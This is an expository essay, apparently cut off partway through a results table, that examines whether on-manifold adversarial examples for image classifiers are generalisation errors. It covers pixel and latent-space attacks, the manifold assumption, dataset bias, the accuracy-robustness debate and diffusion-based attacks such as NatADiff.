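# Adversarial examples on the natural image manifold: generalisation errors and dataset bias

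## What are adversarial examples, the image manifold and dataset bias?

An adversarial example is an input, found by deliberate search, that a classifier mislabels even though its true label is clear. In image recognition, the best-known kind is a photograph with added noise that is too faint for people to notice but changes the classifier's answer. Others are realistic pictures with no added noise, such as a bus in a snowstorm. On one account, these realistic failures are ordinary generalisation errors, which every trained model makes, and they cluster where training data are sparse. Testing that account requires some understanding of how classifiers work, the "manifold" where realistic images lie, and how image collections misrepresent the world.

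### Classifiers and pixel attacks

An image classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an image is a 28 × 28 grid of grey values, so 784 numbers go in and ten probabilities come out. A loss function scores each prediction. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on a set of labelled images, the training set.

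A network's low loss on the training set is weak evidence that it will do well on new images, since a large network can memorise the training images. Developers therefore hold back a test set from the same source and measure the share of those images the network gets wrong, which is the test error. A generalisation error is a mistake on an unseen image from the same distribution as the training data, where "distribution" means how likely the source is to produce each possible image.

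A regular adversarial example comes from running this procedure on the image instead of the weights. The attacker leaves the classifier alone and changes the pixels so that the loss goes up. Write x for the image, y for its true label, f for the classifier, L for the loss and δ for the change. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The cap ε limits how much any single pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change. It is meant to keep the true label fixed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range from black to white can turn any picture uniformly grey, which fools every classifier but is uninformative. The paper sets ε at 0.3 of the range for MNIST. For small colour photographs,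 the usual cap is 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

No formula gives the maximum loss for a deep network, so attackers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss). It starts from a random point within the permitted range around the image. At each step, it computes whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then changes the pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises it. The projection then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to within that limit. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST. Even a cruder attack, with a single step of size ε, cut the accuracy of their ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

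A successful search proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none does, because a better search might have found one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered without outliers, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

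The standard defence is adversarial training, which chooses the weights that minimise the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause on each image with a change within ε. In practice, the developer runs the attack against the current network at every training step, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained this way, reached 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network reached 87.3% on clean images but only 45.8% under attack.

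Those figures have since improved, though adversarial training still reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under a standard battery of four attacks with ε at 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, the best model scores 78.8% on clean images and 62.12% under attack, with ε at only 4/255. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the adversarially trained models lose on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, depending on the benchmark.

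### The manifold assumption

The pixel attack does not have to produce an image that a camera or pen could have made. Someone writing a 5 by hand can slant it, thicken the strokes or place it further to the left. Each variation changes many pixels in a coordinated way while the background stays black. Nearly all other changes to the 784 pixel values produce specks and static that no one would write. Realistic 5s therefore fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel grids, much as a crumpled piece of paper is two-dimensional although it sits in a three-dimensional room.

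Mathematicians call such a sheet a manifold, and the manifold assumption is that realistic images lie on or near one. Changing the slant of the 5 moves the image along the sheet, while turning one corner of the background grey moves it off. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018), the main source for the account examined here, uses the same kind of image to argue that if background pixels never vary in the data, an attack that alters them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution.

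Researchers measure how thin the image manifold is by its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while remaining realistic. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, found that the common datasets have a very low intrinsic dimension relative to their pixel count. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites ranges of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

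The exact figures are less reliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports results from eight estimators on photographs of a sculpted face, where the dimension should be three because only the camera position (two parameters) and the lighting (one) vary. Six estimators gave values between roughly 3.5 and 6, but another gave 10 and the last nearly 26. On MNIST's images of the digit 1, the same eight gave values from about 8 to about 85, most of them under 13. These estimates seem good enough to show that the dimension is low, but not to support a claim that depends on it being 9 rather than 15.

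The image manifold need not be connected. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that images of different classes lie on disconnected pieces, each with its own dimension. This is consistent with the approach of Stutz and colleagues, who use a separate manifold for each class.

A neural network can learn to approximate the manifold of handwritten 5s, even though nobody can write that manifold down. An autoencoder does this with two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. According to earlier results collected in *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), nine or ten numbers are enough to reconstruct MNIST images well. A small step in the latent space, the set of all codes,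 changes a digit's slant or boldness rather than single pixels.

An attacker can also search in latent space by changing an image's latent code, decoding it and checking whether the classifier mislabels the result. A mislabelled result is an on-manifold adversarial example if it is a realistic image that keeps its true label. However, a learned decoder only approximates the manifold, so some of its outputs may lie off it.

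### Dataset bias

Image collections also have their own gaps and recurring patterns. Torralba and Efros (2011) showed this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game they called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections then popular in object recognition and trained a linear classifier to tell which collection an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could do no better than guessing. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

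Some of that reflects the different purposes of the collections, since one contained mainly street scenes and another mainly single objects. So Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five of them and repeated the test. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet tended to include racing cars, and in a third small objects often hid part of the car. These differences affected recognition, with car classifiers averaging a score of 53.4% when tested on the collection that had supplied their training images and 27.5% on the others.

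Torralba and Efros suggested several causes: collectors choose certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in similar ways, labellers disagree about what a word covers, and the "not a car" images are a poor sample of everything that is not a car. The fall from 53.4% to 27.5% combines the effects of all of these, so missing kinds of car alone cannot explain it.

The problem has persisted as collections have grown from thousands of images to billions. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three web-scale collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, both from the wider internet. A modern neural network, trained on a million images from each, identified the source of unseen images with 84.7% accuracy. Guessing gives 33.3%, and twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split one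 collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could memorise small training sets perfectly, but it did no better than chance on new images. The network trained on the real collections must therefore have found differences that recur from image to image.

It is less clear what those differences are. When Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and distorted the colours, accuracy stayed above 75%, so they inferred that the network was using more than technical traces of image processing. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) think Liu and He overlooked one such trace. The three collections differ in their original image sizes, and resizing everything to a common format leaves marks that depend on the original size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a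 size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every image further before enlarging it again, to disturb these marks, cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) give a separate reason for caution, as they found that the internal representations of widely used vision networks carry traces of image compression and even of the camera model.

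Saleknia and Sabokrou then dropped the dataset labels and sorted the images into three groups by similarity of content. The match between these groups and the collections was 47%, not far above chance. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

That conclusion seems too strong. Sorting by similarity separates images by whatever divides them most sharply, and two collections can differ a good deal in content even if content isn't the sharpest division. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) ran a more telling test. They replaced every image with a machine-written caption and trained a model on the text alone, which removed image resolution as a clue. The model still identified the right collection 64% of the time from short captions and 66% from long ones, compared with 82% for a network that saw the original images.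 The two teams also agree on some of the differences in content. Both find, for example, that YFCC is heavy on outdoor scenes. So the collections do differ in content, though by less than 84.7% suggests.

None of these experiments identifies which combinations a collection lacks or shows that a classifier fails on them, and doing either would require a different kind of experiment.

### Two manifolds and two claims

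Dataset bias makes the phrase "the image manifold" ambiguous. It can mean either the manifold of a particular dataset, which contains the images its collectors' methods could have produced, or the wider manifold of all natural images, which contains anything a camera might record. A photograph of a bus in a blizzard at night belongs to the wider manifold, but whether it belongs to the dataset's manifold depends on when and where the collectors photographed buses.

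*Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (Fan and Yezzi, 2018) tries to explain dataset bias and adversarial examples together. It describes the wider natural-image manifold as sparse and broken into many pieces, even within one class. The regions that a network assigns to a class tend to be connected, so on this view the network has to join the pieces somewhat arbitrarily, through parts of the space where it had no training data. The paper presents this as a hypothetical model, and its experiments mostly test training methods inspired by the model, not the geometry itself.

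Suppose a classifier mislabels the picture of the bus in the blizzard. If the dataset's collectors worked only on clear days, the picture lies off the dataset's manifold, and the mistake is a failure under distribution shift, because the picture comes from a different distribution than the training data. If one in ten thousand of the dataset's bus pictures shows a blizzard at night, the picture lies in a sparsely covered region of the dataset's manifold, and the mistake is a generalisation error that would barely change the score on an ordinary test set. In both cases, the picture is on the wider manifold of all natural images. But measuring generalisation on that manifold would require a test set drawn from all natural images, which no one has.

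The account under examination makes two claims:

1. On-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors.
2. These errors reflect combinations of class and circumstances, such as a vehicle at night or in snow, that are rare in the training data.

The claim about generalisation could be true even if the claim about rarity is false, since a classifier might misclassify common pictures, such as buses in daylight. The two claims also fit different manifolds best. It is safest to call a mistake a generalisation error on the dataset's own manifold, where training and test images share a distribution, whereas dataset bias is by definition a mismatch between the dataset and the world in which the classifier has to work. Both claims can be true of the same image, without stretching either term, when it shows a combination that is rare in the dataset but not absent from it.

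## Why would an adversarial example on the manifold be a generalisation error?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. On the manifold assumption, the data distribution puts its probability on or near the image manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example lies there too, so it could have appeared in the test set, and the classifier mislabels it. Such a mistake is a generalisation error whether a researcher drew the image at random or searched for it.

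### The definition and the four claims

The argument depends on what counts as a mistake. If an attacker alters a handwritten 5 until it really is a 6, a classifier that answers "6" is right. For pixel attacks, the cap ε serves to prevent this. A move along the manifold can change many pixels by a large amount, so Stutz and colleagues needed a different safeguard, and they took it from the data distribution. Let x be an image with label y, and x̃ an altered version of it. Under their Definition 1, x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if:

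f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

Here f(x̃) is the classifier's prediction, and p(y | x̃) is the probability of class y, given the image x̃, under the true data distribution. In other words, the classifier mislabels the image even though the original class is still the most probable. Nobody knows the true distribution for real images, so in their experiments they approximated it with a separate image generator for each class.

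The definition does not limit the distance between x̃ and x, although the search does. The original image x matters only because it supplies the label. Any image on the manifold therefore counts as an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it a class other than the image's most probable one, as long as a search can reach it from some image of that most probable class. The link between on-manifold adversarial examples and generalisation errors is therefore almost a matter of definition.

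The claim is one of four that Stutz and colleagues make:

1. Regular adversarial examples leave the manifold.
2. On-manifold adversarial examples exist, and a search can find them using an approximation of the manifold.
3. Robustness to on-manifold adversarial examples is essentially generalisation.
4. Robustness to regular adversarial examples does not necessarily conflict with generalisation. For a fixed model, extra training data improves generalisation without making this robustness worse.

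None of the four concerns dataset bias. The experiments used letters in computer fonts, handwritten characters, small pictures of clothing and photographs of celebrities' faces. The main text reports no tests on night or snow scenes, so the idea that these errors cluster in rare combinations needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Why "non-zero probability" should be "in the support"

Stutz and colleagues justify the third claim by saying that on-manifold adversarial examples "have non-zero probability under the data distribution". This can't be literally true if pixel values vary continuously, as the mathematics of these attacks assumes. Every single image, whether adversarial or an ordinary test image, then has probability zero, just as a randomly chosen person has zero probability of being exactly 170 cm tall to infinitely many decimal places. Using probability density, meaning probability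 per unit of volume, doesn't fix the problem. A thin sheet has no volume in pixel space, so a distribution confined to it has no density there.

The support of the distribution is the notion that works. A point is in the support if every ball around it, however small, has positive probability. A slightly slanted 5 is in the support of the handwritten digits because very similar digits occur, but a 5 with one grey background corner is not, because a small enough ball around it contains no image that could occur.

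With this correction, the argument needs one more step. Suppose that the classifier clearly mislabels an image x̃ in the support. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so it also mislabels the images in some small ball around x̃, provided that their true label is the same. That ball has positive probability, so a randomly drawn test image has some chance of landing in it. The test error must therefore be above zero, and x̃ belongs to the set of mistakes whose total probability is the test error. (Strictly, the test error also includes unavoidable mistakes on ambiguous images, such as a scrawl that could be a 5 or a 6.)

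So the third claim is right that an on-manifold adversarial example is a generalisation error. But the argument doesn't establish how likely an image is to fall in the ball. The probability could be one in ten or one in 10^99.

### How large the error set is and how near it lies

Stutz and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that on-manifold robustness is "nothing different than generalization". That doesn't follow. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, define test error and robustness separately. Test error is the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong. Robustness is the average distance from a random input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong.

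If ink covers 1% of a sheet of paper measuring 20 by 30 centimetres, a pin dropped at random hits ink 1% of the time, however the ink is arranged. If all the ink is in a single blot in one corner, most of the sheet is more than 10 centimetres from it. If the same ink is spread evenly over 60,000 tiny dots, one per square millimetre, every point on the sheet is less than a millimetre from a dot.

In *Adversarial robustness for latent models (2021)*, boundary risk is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but mislabels another input very close to it. This is the part of an attacker's success that test error does not measure.

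Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proved in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that the gap between test error and adversarial error can be large even when the attacker must preserve the true label. In their example, a few features carry information about the class and many others are pure noise. A classifier weighs the informative features correctly but also gives each noise feature a tiny weight. Its test error can be within two percentage points of the best possible while at least 95% of inputs have a label-preserving adversarial example nearby.

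For example, suppose that the informative features give a score averaging +9 for one class and −9 for the other, with a standard deviation of 3, and that there are also 10,000 noise features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The noise raises the test error only from 0.13% to 0.22%. But if an attacker shifts every noise feature by 0.18 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.18 × 0.01 = 18, which is enough to turn +9 into −9. More than 99% of inputs flip, though their true labels stay the same because they don't depend on the noise features. A classifier that ignored those features would have almost the same test error and would be immune to this attack.

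All of these attacked inputs are in the support, because a normal distribution gives every region some probability. They are therefore generalisation errors under the corrected argument. But the attack moved each one 18 standard deviations along a single direction, so no test set would ever contain anything like it. For images, the support is thin and excludes random static, so knowing that an image is in the support tells us more about it. The image can still be extremely improbable, though.

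Cases like this can be common. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) studies consistent attacks, which must leave an input's true score unchanged, not just its label. In a simple setting with linear classifiers and normally distributed inputs, the probability that a random input has a consistent attack of a fixed size approaches 1 as the number of features grows. This holds for most ways of measuring size, unless the classifier's weights line up perfectly with the true ones. Classifiers that use only a few features can behave differently.

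The size of the error set does put an upper limit on robustness, since a large error set can't be far from everything. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for inputs that are strings of n random bits. For any classifier with 1% test error, an attacker can reach a misclassified input by changing about 1.17√n bits on average, or 117 bits when n is 10,000. Because this is only an upper limit, two classifiers with 1% error can still differ greatly in robustness. As Diochnos and colleagues point out, bounds of this kind don't yet cover the distributions that produce images. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* likewise treats a related theorem about spheres as a warning about geometry that proves nothing about real images.

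Trained networks can also have similar accuracy but very different robustness, at least to pixel attacks. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained the same small network on MNIST in several ways. It got 99.20% of test images right with ordinary training and 99.31% with adversarial training. Under a pixel attack with ε at 0.1, the figures were 59.83% and 97.21%. Because pixel attacks tend to leave the manifold, this doesn't refute the claim about on-manifold robustness. Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as extra training images lowered the test error. This is good evidence that on-manifold robustness and test error were strongly related in the networks they trained, but "nothing different" overstates the relationship.

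### The opposing view

Stutz, Hein and Schiele made their fourth claim to counter Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), who argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited training data.

Tsipras and colleagues started from the drop in clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training, which was 12.6 percentage points in their own CIFAR-10 network with ε at 8/255. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the improvement shrank and then became a drop. If the drop were due only to a shortage of data, one would expect more images to reduce it.

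To explain the pattern, they built a toy model with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 features:

- x₁, the strong feature, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1}, the weak features, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose d = 900, η = 0.1 and p = 0.95. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its mean differs between the classes by only 0.2 and its standard deviation is 1. The average of all 900 is very informative, since its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or about 0.033, and its mean of 0.1y therefore lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

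An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. This moves the weak features' mean from 0.1y to −0.1y and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 can't change its sign, and the classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. If a classifier's accuracy on the toy model is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most:

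δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate keeps at most 19% under attack.

Attacked inputs from one class look like ordinary inputs from the other. If an input of class +1 has a correct strong feature, then after the attack that feature still points to +1 but the weak features point to −1. Ordinary inputs of class −1 look exactly like this when their strong feature is misleading, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of all inputs can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, so it can answer "+1" for at most a fifth of inputs with this appearance. But "+1" is the correct answer for the attacked input. Since 95% of attacked inputs have a correct strong feature, they contribute at most 0.95 × 20% = 19% to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

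### The label-change objection

Stutz and colleagues object that the attacked inputs in this model are not adversarial examples, because their true label has changed. The size of the change can be calculated using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the original class's probability to the other class's. Log-odds are 0 when the classes are equally likely and negative when the other class is more likely.

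For an input of class +1, the strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about +2.9, to the log-odds when it is correct. Each weak feature contributes 2η times its value. After the attack, the 900 weak features typically add up to −90 and so contribute −18. The total is about −15, so the odds are more than three million to one that an input with these features belongs to class −1. By the same calculation, the attack changes the most probable class for about 99.4% of all inputs. The classifier that uses only the strong feature is robust here because its answer stays the same even when the features as a whole overwhelmingly favour the other class.

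In their appendix, Stutz and colleagues work through a smaller version with p = 0.9 and a single weak feature of mean 3y. They choose an easy case, an input whose strong feature was already misleading, so both features indicate the other class after the attack. Their conclusion also holds for a typical input, whose strong feature is correct, because its log-odds after the attack are still about −15.8. They acknowledge that the objection depends on how they define an adversarial example.

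Suggala and colleagues turned the objection into a general theorem. If an attack counts only when it preserves the most probable class, the most accurate possible classifier is also the most robust, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict. This is close to a tautology, because a classifier that always gives the most probable class can't be fooled by a change that leaves that class in place. Their results for the usual definition, where the attacker need not preserve the label, are more informative. Accuracy and robustness still don't conflict if the most probable class stays the same everywhere within ε of essentially every input that can occur. Otherwise, training that puts enough weight on robustness will reduce accuracy. In the toy model, almost every input has a point within ε where the most probable class is different.

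### Whose label counts for photographs?

A natural reply to the objection is that photographs are different. People still see a panda after an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of one, so by the human standard the label hasn't changed and a classifier that outputs "gibbon" is wrong. Vilucchio and colleagues note that most practical work on robustness in computer vision assumes that such noise leaves the label unchanged.

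Definition 1 can't settle the matter because, according to the first of the four claims, the noisy panda image is off the manifold, and the data distribution assigns no meaningful class probabilities to images outside its support. Stutz and colleagues restrict their definition to inputs that the distribution can produce and leave a more general one for future work. Their objection shows that the toy model doesn't prove a conflict between accuracy and label-preserving robustness, but it leaves open whether such a conflict exists for photographs with pixel noise.

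Tsipras and colleagues connect their model to photographs by supposing that a dataset contains faint patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. Reversing these patterns would change the best statistical predictor's answer, but people would still see the same object. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that reliance on such brittle patterns may be one reason why networks outscore people on some benchmarks.

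The theorem fits less well here if people assigned the labels by looking at the pictures, because what they saw should predict the labels almost perfectly. The visible content is then the strong feature, with p close to 1, and the bound is weak. At p = 0.99, it allows a classifier with 99% accuracy to keep 99% accuracy under attack. So the theorem seems to matter mainly for datasets where the visible content leaves doubt about the label, for example because labellers disagreed.

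Yang and colleagues tried to settle the question by measuring how far apart real image classes lie. For every image, they found the closest training image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance within the training set was 0.212 of the brightness range, whereas attacks usually change pixel values by at most 0.031. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094, after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

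They then proved that a classifier can have both perfect accuracy and robustness when classes are this far apart. Suppose that all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier chooses the class with the nearest possible image. An attack smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's choice can't change. The toy model doesn't satisfy the assumption because its normal distributions overlap everywhere.

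The proof is sound, but the measurements support it less than they appear to. The proof requires the distance between all possible images of each class, and Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in the datasets. With many features, even heavily overlapping classes look well separated in a finite sample. Two random inputs from opposite classes of the toy model will almost certainly differ by more than 2, ten times the attack size, in at least one of the 900 weak features, and a sample of a million inputs would almost certainly contain no exception. The toy model would therefore pass the same test, although accuracy and robustness provably conflict in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results on the full distribution, but still conclude that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification.

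Human judgement gives some independent evidence. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that pixel changes of 0.1 can alter the true label of some CIFAR-10 images. That is about three times the usual attack size, and they regard it as an open question whether smaller changes can also alter the label.

Yang and colleagues' training experiments support their view better. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation. On the house numbers, this raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its accuracy under attack from 54.17% to 57.90%. Since both improved, at least part of the usual loss of clean accuracy must come from the training method and not from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. An ordinary network with dropout still did better on clean images, at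 96.66%.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, points out that several classifiers can be optimal under attack yet differ in their accuracy on clean inputs. Training that selected the most accurate of these could also lessen the loss of clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

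## How are on-manifold adversarial examples found, and are they really on the manifold?

Stutz and colleagues find on-manifold adversarial examples by attacking an image's latent code instead of its pixels. This guarantees only that a generator can produce the resulting image, so whether the image is a generalisation error depends on how closely the generator matches the real manifold.

### Searching through latent space

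Write enc and dec for the encoder and decoder, z = enc(x) for the latent code of the original image x, and ζ for the change to that code. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every i

This is the pixel attack with a decoder in the middle, and the cap η now limits how far each latent number can move. The search runs as follows:

1. Encode the image to get its latent code z.
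2. Add a small random change ζ, within the cap.
3. Decode z + ζ into an image.
4. Run the classifier on that image and compute the loss for the original label y.
5. Work backwards through the classifier and the decoder to find how each latent number affects the loss, then move ζ in the direction that raises it and clip any number that exceeds the cap.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the predicted label changes or the steps run out.

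With learned generators, Stutz and colleagues used latent codes of ten numbers, a cap of 0.3 and up to 40 steps. They kept each number between −2 and 2 so that the decoder never received a code far outside the range it was built for.

Each latent number controls one coordinated pattern of pixels, and the attacker can combine only ten such patterns, so it can add little arbitrary noise. The searches made changes that a person could describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues found these on-manifold examples much harder to obtain than regular adversarial examples.

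The cap η alone doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same, because a decoder trained on all digits can turn a 5 smoothly into a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore use a separate decoder for each class, since one trained only on 5s hasn't learned to produce 6s.

This safeguard is incomplete because Definition 1 requires the original class to be the most probable one for the altered image, while a decoder for 5s shows at most that the image could be a 5. The paper's FONTS dataset, for example, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 computer fonts, which a program shifts, shears, resizes and rotates by up to 90 degrees. A capital I with serifs looks much like an H when turned on its side. The program can produce this picture with the label I even if H is the more probable class.

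Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, use one generator for all classes, with one input for the class and separate inputs for other visible features. The search holds the class input fixed. If the classifier's prediction differs from the class input, they count the classifier as wrong because they consider the generator more robust. That may be reasonable for handwritten digits, but it assumes that the generated image still shows the intended class, which a sceptic would want to check.

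### What other search methods guarantee

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) also searched near an image's latent code, but they sampled codes at random instead of following a gradient. Their method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on a system whose weights are secret. But random sampling can easily miss a small region of errors, especially when the code is long. A failed random search is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed gradient search.

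According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) created images from scratch by searching the latent space of a generator that takes a class as input. The search can find images that don't resemble any particular photograph in the dataset. But because there is no original image with a known label, the label is correct only if the generator produced an image of the class it was given.

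Eigenspace attacks are a simpler approach that needs no neural generator. They compute the main directions in which the training images vary and change an image only along those directions. Each change follows a common pattern in the data, but the result isn't guaranteed to be realistic, because the directions define a flat space and the manifold is curved. For example, in a flat space, the midpoint between an image with a 5 on the left and an image with a 5 on the right is an image with two faint 5s.

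Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, try to capture the manifold's curvature directly from the data. They link each training image to its near neighbours, derive coordinates for the manifold from the resulting network, and use these to project new points onto it. The method has mathematical guarantees that neural generators lack, but these apply in the limit of unlimited data. With a finite dataset, the method must average over wider neighbourhoods where images are scarce, so its estimate of the manifold is coarsest around rare combinations.

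Rendering is the most reliable way to control the label. A graphics program draws an object from explicit parameters, such as camera position and lighting, and the attacker searches over those parameters for images that the classifier gets wrong. A rendered bus is still a bus from any angle (although a person may not recognise it from underneath), and the attacker can tell from the parameters exactly which circumstances caused the error. But the label is guaranteed only for scenes the program can draw, and a rendered scene may differ from a photograph in ways that affect the classifier.

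Most recent work uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To create a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. An attacker can influence each step.

Diffusion attacks differ greatly in how much of the original image they keep. In a comparison of twelve images in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), DiffAttack kept the content and layout of each photograph, ACA replaced large parts of it, and NatADiff produced an entirely new picture of the class.

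### NatADiff

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, set out to synthesise the kind of mistake that classifiers make on real photographs. They define three kinds of adversarial sample, using O(x) for the label that a perfect human observer would give:

- A natural adversarial sample is a natural image x with f(x) ≠ O(x).
- A constrained adversarial sample is a natural image plus a change δ no larger than ε, with f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ).
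- An unconstrained adversarial sample is any permitted input x with f(x) ≠ O(x).

Under these definitions, every natural adversarial sample is also a constrained one, because δ can be zero, and every constrained sample is also an unconstrained one. Natural adversarial samples are test errors, whether or not anyone searched for them, so they are again linked to generalisation by definition. Using a human observer avoids the problem that the data distribution assigns no meaningful class probabilities off the manifold. But the definitions don't provide a way to tell whether a synthetic picture counts as natural.

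Earlier diffusion attacks such as AdvDiff (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) generated images in the ordinary way, but at each denoising step they also nudged the picture in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for a chosen wrong class. Collins and colleagues object that the easiest way to raise that probability in an ordinary classifier is to add faint pixel noise. When they generated the same picture with and without the nudges, the two versions barely differed, so the attack had only added a regular adversarial perturbation to a realistic generated picture.

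A generator with a code of ten numbers can produce little such noise, but modern image generators use codes of thousands of numbers. The better a generator reproduces fine detail, the more easily an attacker can use it to produce noise.

NatADiff counters this in two ways. The first is to steer the picture towards the overlap of two classes. Collins and colleagues start from the observation that misclassified photographs often contain something associated with the wrong class, such as the snowbanks beside a school bus that a classifier labelled a snowplough. To make a burger that a classifier labels "banana", NatADiff steers each denoising step in this direction:

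(1 − μ) × (direction towards "burger") + μ × (direction towards "banana and burger")

The method then adds guidance from the classifier. With μ at 0.2, the value Collins and colleagues chose, the result should still be a burger but with some banana-like features. The part of the guidance that μ controls comes from the diffusion model and doesn't depend on the classifier under attack.

Second, NatADiff averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the current picture before computing the push. Faint noise usually has to line up exactly with the pixels, so crops, rotations and small shifts weaken it. A yellow, curved shape still looks like a banana after a small rotation. Averaging therefore favours visible features over noise.

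NatADiff also adds noise back to the picture at some stages and removes it again, so that the diffusion model can repair unrealistic results.

### What the results show

Collins and colleagues used each version of NatADiff to make 2,000 pictures meant to fool one ImageNet classifier, then tested whether the attack transferred, meaning that the pictures also fooled other classifiers. The table shows their results for attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used network. The averages exclude ResNet-50 itself, unlike the ones Collins and colleagues report. A "random target" is a wrong class picked at random, and a "similar target" is the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the true class.

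| Pictures | ResNet-50 error | Average error of eight other classifiers | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 94.7 |
| Pixel attack | 99.4% | 7.3% | not reported |
| Classifier push alone, random target | 99.6% | 31.4% | 92.4 |
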